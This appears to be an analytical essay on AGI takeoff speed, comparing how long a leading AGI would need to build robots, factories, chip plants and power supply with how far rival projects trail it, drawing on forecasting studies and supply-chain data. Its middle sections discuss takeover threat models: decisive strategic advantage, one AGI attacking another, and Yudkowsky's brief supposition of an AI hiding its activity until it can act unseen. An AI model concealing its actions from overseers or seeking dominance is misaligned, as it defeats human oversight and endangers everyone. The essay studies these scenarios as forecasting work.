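# Would several AGI projects arrive before the first one could build physical power? The build-out window and takeoff speed

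## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition, which covers systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The first AGI would be software running in data centres. It might design a robot or a power station on its first day, but building them, and the factories and chip plants that supply their parts, would still take time.

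Other developers would keep working in the meantime. If the runner-up reaches AGI six months after the leader, and the leader needs several years to turn its lead into physical power, then at least two AGI projects will exist before either can overpower the human economy or do without it. If the leader needs only a few weeks, it may well still be the only one. The number of AGI projects in this early period therefore depends on how long the leader takes to build physical power compared with how far behind the other developers are.

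The build-out window, W, is the time from the first AGI to physical capability large enough to give its owner dominance or independence from the human economy. The lag, L, is the calendar time between one project reaching a given capability and another reaching it. A project arrives inside the window if L is less than W. For example, if W is three years and three followers trail the leader by six months, fourteen months and four years, the first two arrive in time. If W were four months, none of them would. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by sale, copying, publication, hiring or theft, shortens L. A leader who finds a quicker route to physical power shortens W.

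Much of the disagreement about W is about how two processes relate. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI doing AI research, without needing more chips. An industrial explosion is accelerating physical production, in which automated factories and robots make more factories and robots. It is usually measured by its doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots, or physical output, takes to double. Software could improve rapidly for months while physical production had barely begun to accelerate.

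### Arriving, catching up and staying independent

The condition L < W means only that others will arrive in time, not that they will keep up with the leader, who continues to improve while they catch up to its old position. A follower six months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but only one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month.

A project is independent if its developer can reach and run AGI without the leader's permission, models or hardware. A company that licenses the leader's model or rents the leader's chips might offer AGI to its customers, but it isn't independent, because it could lose access as soon as the leader ends the contract.

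A follower can also matter without catching up to the leader. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that the first superintelligence may not gain such an advantage, because AIs only slightly less intelligent may be able to resist it. An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds the most capable AI and the power it brings, and multipolar if several comparable actors hold them.

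### The debate of 2008

The argument took its present shape in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies and each invention helping the next inventor. Yudkowsky thought a generally intelligent AI might improve itself very fast, which they both called "foom".

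Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). UberTool finds a set of tools that can improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the loop until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could support this kind of loop, and whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

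Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the next. The gap widens with cumulative advantage and when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards. In his reading of history, the gains from farming and industry spread more widely than those from the origin of life, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He used recursivity and cumulative advantage to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

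Engelbart's case is weaker evidence than it seems. His tools sped up some of his engineers' work, but the engineers still did the thinking, which an AGI would do itself. The case does show how little a self-improvement loop can achieve when it speeds up only part of the work.

In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson argued that they would not. He wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that one team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to dominating the world within a few weeks.

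### Bostrom sets takeoff against the gap between projects

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI, or an economy run by AI, far beyond it. Bostrom timed it from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence and sorted the possibilities by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his basic equation:

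Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and attention, and then because the AI would do more of the work. After a point he called crossover, most of the system's improvement comes from its own actions, and each gain speeds up the next. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, since a project could buy far more hardware or let the AI read everything humans have written. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

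The guide expressed doubts about this argument, mainly about the step from "effort is rising" to "crossover is near". If Google made its search engine ten per cent faster to use, and its staff spend perhaps half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback loop would take a very long time to get going. A commenter added that the easy gains Bostrom listed, such as reading the internet, would probably be used up before AI reached human level.

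Bostrom's next chapter considers competing projects. Katja Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7* that leading projects in the historical cases he considered were a few months to a few years ahead of those behind them. If takeoff takes days, the leader will finish before a project two months behind has begun its own takeoff, while a takeoff of decades leaves time for many projects to go through it at once. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

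Overlap does not keep the follower competitive if takeoff accelerates, because the same lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability. In a made-up case, the leader's capability doubles in eight months, then in four, then two, then one, and so on, while a follower stays four months behind on the same curve. At month eight the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. By month fifteen the ratio is nearly five, and two weeks later it is nearly nine.

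Bostrom thought that even a project able to watch the leader closely would need time to switch to the leader's better approach. One commenter on Grace's summary objected that a government with access to the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the code might be specific to the leader's computers, and that the follower might take a while to admit that its own approach was losing.

This comparison uses the length of takeoff in place of W. That substitution works if superintelligence brings dominance almost immediately. If a superintelligent system must still wait for factories, the window lasts longer than the takeoff and more projects can arrive within it.

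### Christiano and the nearly-as-good runner-up

In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed a dissent to Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition. In his view, a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined unless its advantage outweighs its smaller size, and it usually gains most by selling or leasing that technology. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

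One participant in the discussion thought this bar was too high, because a project might win by controlling the world's armies or by stealing faster than the world economy grows. Christiano answered that theft only works for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought it more likely that an economically dominant firm would have its assets seized by force. His reply deserves some weight here because he saw the leader's physical exposure during the build-out as a danger to the leader.

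Christiano argued this more fully in a 2018 essay, and Yudkowsky replied to it passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano's essay argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that produces growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The world will therefore already be changing drastically when the most powerful systems appear. If the same premise holds between competitors on a given date, the runner-up is nearly a match for the leader.

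Yudkowsky argued that similar technology need not have similar effects. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech", he wrote, but nowhere near ten per cent of the human impact on the environment. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Christiano's essay had already addressed the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas developers will be. Yudkowsky thought this gave no positive reason to expect a smooth curve. The dispute matters for projects behind the leader because, if capability has thresholds of this kind, a project three months short of one could lose almost everything.

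People who share Christiano's gradualism also disagree about what follows from it. Daniel Kokotajlo states his view in the title of *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published by AI Impacts.

### The polarity problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this into the question of how likely a unipolar outcome is, given at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI, and called it the polarity problem. They use "AGI" only for systems of that sort, which is narrower than the usual meaning. They start from the idea that one system will probably end up alone if it gains power quickly compared with the lag before the next system appears.

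They then make this precise with four durations. Both systems need a takeoff time T before they can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The later system starts after a lag L. An attack takes time A to prepare and carry out, and a defence takes time D. The first system can attack at T + A, and the second has its defence in place at L + T + D. The outcome is unipolar if

T + A < L + T + D, which reduces to A < L + D.

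Takeoff time, T, cancels out because it is the same for both systems in the model. This is surprising given Bostrom's emphasis on takeoff speed. Speed still matters indirectly, since systems that are already very advanced when takeoff ends would have shorter attack and defence times.

The inequality also means that a lag counts heavily against the follower, who must defend faster than the leader attacks by at least the length of the lag. In one worked example, the lag is months while attack and defence take days, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is at least 92 per cent. In another, the average lag is 15 units of time, the attack time is 30 and the defence time is 3, and the probability is about 0.3 per cent.

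If the leader cannot attack successfully until it has built its robots and factories, attack time is at least as long as W, and a follower is safe if L + D is less than W. This test is stricter than only requiring the follower to arrive within the window. With a 36-month window, a follower 14 months behind arrives with 22 months left, which is too late if its defence takes 24 months to prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, however, focus mainly on cyberattacks, which need no factories, and they provisionally judge that attack times are likely to be short.

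### Three measures of takeoff speed

Bostrom measures takeoff from the point at which AI reaches human level. Christiano uses world output instead, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent recently. In the fast case, as the 2018 essay describes it, annual growth jumps from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent, with no period at 30 per cent in between.

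In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson did not use Bostrom's measure because it leaves out the run-up to human-level AI, where he thought the larger disagreement lay. He did not use economic output because he worried that bottlenecks could keep explosive progress from showing up in the figures.

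Davidson's estimate rests on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. He guessed that training AGI takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do the 20 per cent, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. If human investment alone multiplied effective compute by ten every two years, crossing the gap would take eight years. A fuller model, in which partly automated research speeds up further research, shortens that to five. Running the model many times over a range of assumptions gives a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. He guessed that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less than one more year, because AGI would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold. The model leaves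 out delays in deployment, so it gives little guidance on how soon anything would get built.

Different measures of takeoff speed can give different results for the same world. In one imaginary world, AI takes three years to go from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence follows four months later. Factories are built slowly, so output doubles over the next four years and only after that doubles in a single year.

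| Measure | Starts at | Ends at | Result in this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Four months: quick, though "moderate" on his scale |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling of output | A one-year doubling of output | Slow |
| Davidson | AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to automate 100% | Three years, close to his median |

The mismatch can also run the other way, with steady AI progress producing a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually but remains too small a part of the economy to move total output until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose the AI-run part begins at 0.01% of world output and grows tenfold a year while everything else stands still. After three years it has added a tenth to world output. Over the next two years total output grows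 tenfold, without first going through the four-year doubling that a slow takeoff requires.

Surveyed AI researchers also expect a long delay between AI becoming capable of work and the economy using it for that work. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. This 69-year gap is much larger than the ten to fifteen years by which changes of wording alone can shift such answers.

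Of the three measures, Christiano's comes closest to W, because world output includes what factories make. But a project might gain dominance well before output doubles, or long after. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra proposes a more relevant measure, the speed of progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and robotics. She imagines AI that automates all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028. On the fast view, software improves for months with little visible physical change, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives within months, weeks or even days. A six-month lead in AI could then mean a lead of centuries in weapons. On the slow view, AI speeds up its own progress only as robots also take over the physical work of making chips and machines. That takes years, so a developer six months behind would reach AGI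 while most of that construction still lay ahead.

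## How soon could the first robots, factories and data centres be built?

An AGI would order its first machines from factories that people built and run, and would wait behind those factories' existing orders. The new machines would probably take one to three years to arrive, and until then ordinary construction and delivery times would limit how fast it could build.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated what industry could do in that time. They imagined that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that neither money nor demand limited production. For one estimate of yearly output three years later, they extrapolated from present trends and past emergencies. For the other, they worked out what a robot factory needs and which parts would run out first.

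Both estimates assume that human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and both exclude robots that build more robots. They therefore describe what today's industry could do with great effort, and AI managers might well do better. But the estimates count time from when capable robots exist, which might be months or years after the first AGI.

### From thousands of robots to millions

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output, 2022–2025 | Yearly output by end of 2030, cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
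|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | none given | none given |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | none given | none given |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The estimates for 2030 assume that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They put more weight on data for quadrupeds, four-legged robots that companies already use for inspection and security.

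To see how much an emergency could speed up production, they compared its yearly growth before and after six shocks. The last column divides the growth rate after each shock by the rate before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
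| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times, based on the cases they think most comparable. They assume that by the end of 2027 makers produce 200,000 humanoids a year and double that every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. The speed-up raises growth to 3.5 to 5.5 times a year, so output reaches roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year after three years. It is hard to know whether wartime is a generous comparison. Governments at war could order car makers to build tanks, and an AI company has no such power, but demand for a machine that replaces manual workers could be far larger than demand for tanks.

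The second method gives lower numbers, mainly because new factories take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months, or six to nine at best, and that it takes two years or more in most Western countries. Western firms could save time by refitting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

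This difference in construction time could outweigh a lead in AI. Suppose an American company reaches AGI first and starts a robot factory on bare ground, and a Chinese company reaches AGI a year later. Counting from the date of the American company's AGI, the Chinese factory could open after 18 to 21 months and the American one after 24 or more, unless the American company had found a car plant to convert.

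Finding workers looks easier. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which would need 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers, one common type, each year, and a simple humanoid needs six. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry buys any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers don't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could expand output ten- to thirtyfold after a shock.

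Building capacity would still take up much of the first year. They conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well.

Billions of people do physical work. Ten million humanoids, even if each did the work of six people, would replace only about 60 million workers, far too few for independence from the human economy. On these figures, the build-out window would still be open three years after capable robots appeared. Dominance might come sooner, because drone makers depend less on specialised factories and could be producing 100 to 200 million drones a year by then. A leader that wanted military power might care more about drones than about humanoids.

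Other estimates are much further apart. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guesses that a superintelligence could make the scale-up two to ten times faster than anything in the past, and that production could reach a billion robots within five years. Growth at the top of the wartime range, 5.5 times a year from a base of 200,000, would also reach a billion a year in five years, but only if makers never had to wait for new factories or gears. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable robots ten to twenty years after a humanoid prototype with all of a person's physical abilities. The speaker compares this with Waymo, whose self-driving cars basically work already but which still needs years to build up its fleet. The comparison is weaker if AI is managing the factories, though regulators might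 be no quicker.

### AI-directed human labour

A leader could get more physical work done before it had any new robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, describes an early stage in which AI directs human workers. The workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch what they did and advise them on the spot. The AI would also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories, and adjust the plans of large projects as work went on. This requires only cognitive ability from the AI, so it could start soon after AGI, as fast as workers and regulators allowed.

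Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive, better organisation would triple output, and the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. Together these give a twelvefold increase, which Forethought rounds down. It describes the calculation as rough, and all three factors look generous.

The estimate that individual productivity could double comes from studies of workers within the same firm. In these studies, the best workers, roughly one in a thousand (three standard deviations above the mean), produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Good instructions could fix slow methods and many mistakes, but they would help less if a worker lacks strength or practice.

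David Manheim, responding to the note, objected that this calculation assumes worker quality is normally distributed, which rules out a few workers being many times better than the rest. If some workers are that much better, bringing everyone up to their level would do far more than double output. He added that most productivity studies measure work where such extremes can't appear. Todd replied that the studies he had seen usually found a normal distribution even with objective measures, and that clearly skewed results came mainly from elite knowledge work, but he conceded that studies might miss some effects, such as a worker's influence on team morale.

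Todd seems right about manual work, since nobody lays bricks at fifty times the average speed. Manheim's objection is stronger for decisions about what to build and how to organise it. Gains from better decisions would mostly count under the second factor, better-run organisations.

For that factor, Forethought relies on studies in which firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. An AGI would be good at planning, so a large gain is likely. But top firms may also have newer machines, which advice can't supply, and better workers, whose effect is already included in the first factor.

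Doubling the manual workforce is the weakest of the three. Manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so their number couldn't double even if every office worker switched to manual work. A rich country might come closer, but the new workers would need training, tools and somewhere to work.

If we take the low ends of the first two ranges, 1.5 and 1.7, and add a fifth more manual workers, the increase is threefold instead of tenfold. That would still transform an economy, but it would help least where something other than labour is scarce, as with reducers.

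AI-directed labour could shorten the window by speeding up construction, but it can't make the leader independent, because the leader would need the cooperation of millions of people. A follower with its own AGI could also direct other workers in the same way, using the phones those workers already have.

### Chip plants and data centres

More AI needs more chips, and chip plants are slow to build. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study that models two competing economies, gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. So for at least two and a half years after the first AGI appears, all the AGI projects would probably be sharing the output of chip plants that were already built or under construction when it appeared.

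The fastest data centres take less time than that range. Elon Musk's company xAI says it finished its Colossus data centre in Memphis in four months, after others had told it to expect 24, according to a quote in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck by the investment firm BOND. xAI built Colossus inside an old Electrolux factory, whereas builders on an ordinary project spend most of the first year levelling the site, laying foundations and putting up the steel and outer walls, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*.

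Larger sites take a little longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the biggest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Quartz (2026), using Epoch AI's research, reported that five data centres of at least a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power station, were due to open in 2026. xAI was aiming to get the fastest, Colossus 2, to that size in twelve months. Each of the five belongs to a different company, so a leader that reached AGI soon would begin its build-out when rivals already had very large data centres.

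Epoch AI measures these times from the start of construction, which many projects never reach. The data vendor SynMax counted nearly 600 projects announced for 2026, totalling over 30 gigawatts. It now expects about 200, totalling around 10 gigawatts. In the main US markets, capacity under construction fell at the end of 2025 for the first time since 2020, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited by Archdesk, a construction software company. CBRE linked the slower starts to delays over permits, zoning and power.

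Local opposition can also keep a project from starting. Epoch AI lists it as a risk to Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, along with the difficulty of financing and equipping sites at that scale. Lordstown, home to one Stargate project, has banned new data centres, and a site in Michigan faces local opposition.

### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

Data centres and robot factories both need electricity, and the equipment that supplies it has some of the longest queues. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, shipped 5 gigawatts of them in the third quarter of 2026 and signed orders and reservations for another 11, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). It now has 122 gigawatts under contract, about six years of shipments at that quarter's rate, and has begun selling delivery slots for 2032. Only about a fifth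 of its gas customers are buying for data centres, so an AI developer would compete with electricity companies around the world.

The wait for a gas turbine from Siemens Energy is about three years (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). GE Vernova plans to raise its yearly capacity from 20 to 30 gigawatts by 2030, though an analyst quoted in the same article thinks this depends on firm orders. Siemens Energy's executives say that high demand could last through 2035 and that the US midterm elections are unlikely to slow orders from data centres (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

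Transformers, which change voltage so that power stations, long-distance lines and buildings can connect, take almost as long. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives average waits of 128 weeks for large ones and 144 weeks for the largest, which connect power stations to the grid. These averages come from a survey in the second quarter of 2025, according to *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高* (赵), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article also reports that new North American factories should start production around 2028. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

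Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimate that, if demand stays high, the US will be almost 15 per cent short of transformers over the next four years, and about 25 per cent short if trade is disrupted. Tuddenham (2026) describes their study in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* and adds that utilities need years to build and connect the capacity that AI developers want now.

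Developers can get round a slow grid connection by generating their own power. Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, will run on its own gas plant at first and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But developers also have to wait for large turbines.

### What better planning could shorten

The simplest remedy is to order early. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to sell their power to Microsoft. A company that expects to build AGI can also place its orders before it has AGI, and so can its rivals.

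An AGI could look for buildings to convert and arrange for staff to train during construction. It could also help with the remedies that the Johns Hopkins researchers propose, such as standard designs that would make transformers interchangeable and sensors that track the load on each one. The gap between ordinary projects and the fastest ones gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Tesla took eight months to build a factory in Shanghai, compared with two years or more for a Western factory, and xAI took four months instead of 24. That suggests a speed-up of three to six times, although xAI's result depended on finding a suitable empty factory.

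A rich leader could also pay to move up the queue. Yury Dvorkin, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, told Tuddenham's readers to expect transformers to go first to the highest bidder. But moving up the queue doesn't increase the supply of transformers. It would help a leader that wants a few more data centres, but it would be much less useful to one trying to outgrow the rest of the economy, which would soon need more equipment than the whole industry makes.

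Planning would help least with getting raw materials, heavy equipment and other people's consent. Only one US mill makes the special steel that large transformers need. The US could run short of copper as early as 2027, and a new mine takes much longer to open than a robot factory. An AGI might write a faultless permit application in minutes, but the town could still reject it. Chip plants are the clearest case, since Sytsma estimates that they take at least two and a half years to build. If the leader needs new chip plants before it can dominate, and can't build them faster than Sytsma estimates, every project less than two and a half years behind will reach AGI before the leader can dominate.

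## How fast would an automated economy grow after that?

Once robots can staff factories, factories can make their own workers. In an ordinary economy, a new car plant needs people to run it, so extra machines soon stop being worth their cost. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out equipment. He argues that AGI would make it worth reinvesting far more, because each new factory could come with its own workforce. The economy could then grow as fast as its machines could copy themselves.

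An automated economy could keep growing without inventions, because it could build more workers along with more of everything else. Economists usually expect a rich country to need new ideas to keep growing, because it can't manufacture people. Inventions would make the automated economy's growth accelerate. In the standard models that Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reviews, doubling every input more than doubles output, because a larger economy also innovates more. The length of the build-out window therefore depends on how long the first doublings take with today's technology and how quickly the doubling time then shrinks.

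### Two rough estimates of one year

Forethought makes two estimates of how long the stock of robots and other machines would take to double at first. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it. One compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

Doubling time = value of the factories' capital / value they add each year

A billion-dollar factory that adds a billion dollars of value a year could pay for a copy of itself in a year. For all US manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, which works out to about two years. Both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), which reproduces Bureau of Economic Analysis data, puts value added that year at $2,684.5 billion. Manufacturing corporations already owned $1.17 trillion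 of plant and equipment in late 2000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report*. The error doesn't affect the result, because both numbers are a thousand times too small. Forethought also prints this formula and the next one with the numerator and denominator swapped, but does the calculations correctly.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year estimate. It may be too low because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and because the ratio ignores the cost of labour, which is roughly half the cost of producing capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought guesses that superhuman AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Its final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

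The other estimate is the time a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost:

Doubling time = cost of making the robot / value of its work in a year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes a robot would be worth six times that, because it would work three times the hours and be twice as productive. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months.

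Forethought considers this too fast, because the cost of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one, each robot's share of that cost is ten times as large. Builders would also have to put up factories in weeks. These problems mostly disappear if doubling takes two years, so Forethought raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then cuts that estimate by up to half, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of the cost, and arrives at about a year or less.

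The agreement between the two methods on a year is weaker support than it seems. One starts at two years and the other at five months, and the adjustments that bring them both to a year are guesses about as large as that gap. The factory ratio also leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturing relies on, and it counts goods such as shampoo and breakfast cereal as if they could be used to build a new factory. Forethought's estimate for the real world is less precise, with the first doublings expected to take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while the stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

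### Binder's input-output method

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), accounts for the missing mines and power stations by counting what every industry needs from every other. The US government publishes this information in input-output tables, which show, for instance, how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The most recent detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. The series uses 398 of those industries and adds data on how much equipment and building space each one needs and how fast these wear out.

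The method has a respectable record. Wassily Leontief, who developed it in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy of 1950 still ran on human labour, so his success is weak evidence that the method would work for an economy with a completely different mix of industries.

To get a growth rate from the tables, Binder uses a model by the mathematician John von Neumann. As *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains, the model looks for the mix of activities that lets every good expand together at the highest constant rate. In Binder's version, with nothing set aside for consumption, the condition is

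x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the largest g that some mix of industries can sustain.

Suppose an economy's only product is machines, and 100 machines make 100 new ones a year. Production uses up 20 of the new machines and another 10 replace machines that wear out, which leaves 70 to add to the stock. The growth rate is then 0.7 a year and, if growth compounds continuously, the stock doubles in 0.69/0.7 years, or almost exactly one year.

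For the real tables, Binder adds one complication at a time. Each row below gives doubling times in years and keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
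| New equipment and buildings take time to enter service | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. His main estimate, that the economy doubles roughly every year, or in under two years with construction delays, therefore holds as long as people reinvest nearly everything. The table also shows that robots themselves matter little, because most of the capital is in buildings, machinery and power supply. But Binder overstates this when he writes in the essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. In his own calculations, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5 when plants run day and night.

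Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect because builders buy materials gradually. A factory that takes a year to finish ties up its materials for about six months on average. Even with an average wait of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, output would double in 1.5 years, before allowing for consumption or costlier mining.

One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chip production would be the main bottleneck because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that its builders could make up for long delays by building more chip plants. That answer works for an economy that has been growing steadily for years, when plants started earlier are already opening, but not just after the first AGI, when a chip plant started then would take at least two and a half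 years to open.

Raw materials would slow growth only slightly at first. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, and Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would take just 0.02 off a yearly growth rate of 0.79. Oil is a bigger problem, since building four times today's capital would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar power with batteries would lower the growth rate to 0.45, so the economy would double every year and a half. These estimates cover only the first few doublings. By the time the economy was ten times its present size, miners would be digging ore that contained only about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, but the calculation can't be extended to an economy a thousand times today's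 size without changing the mix of materials it assumes.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

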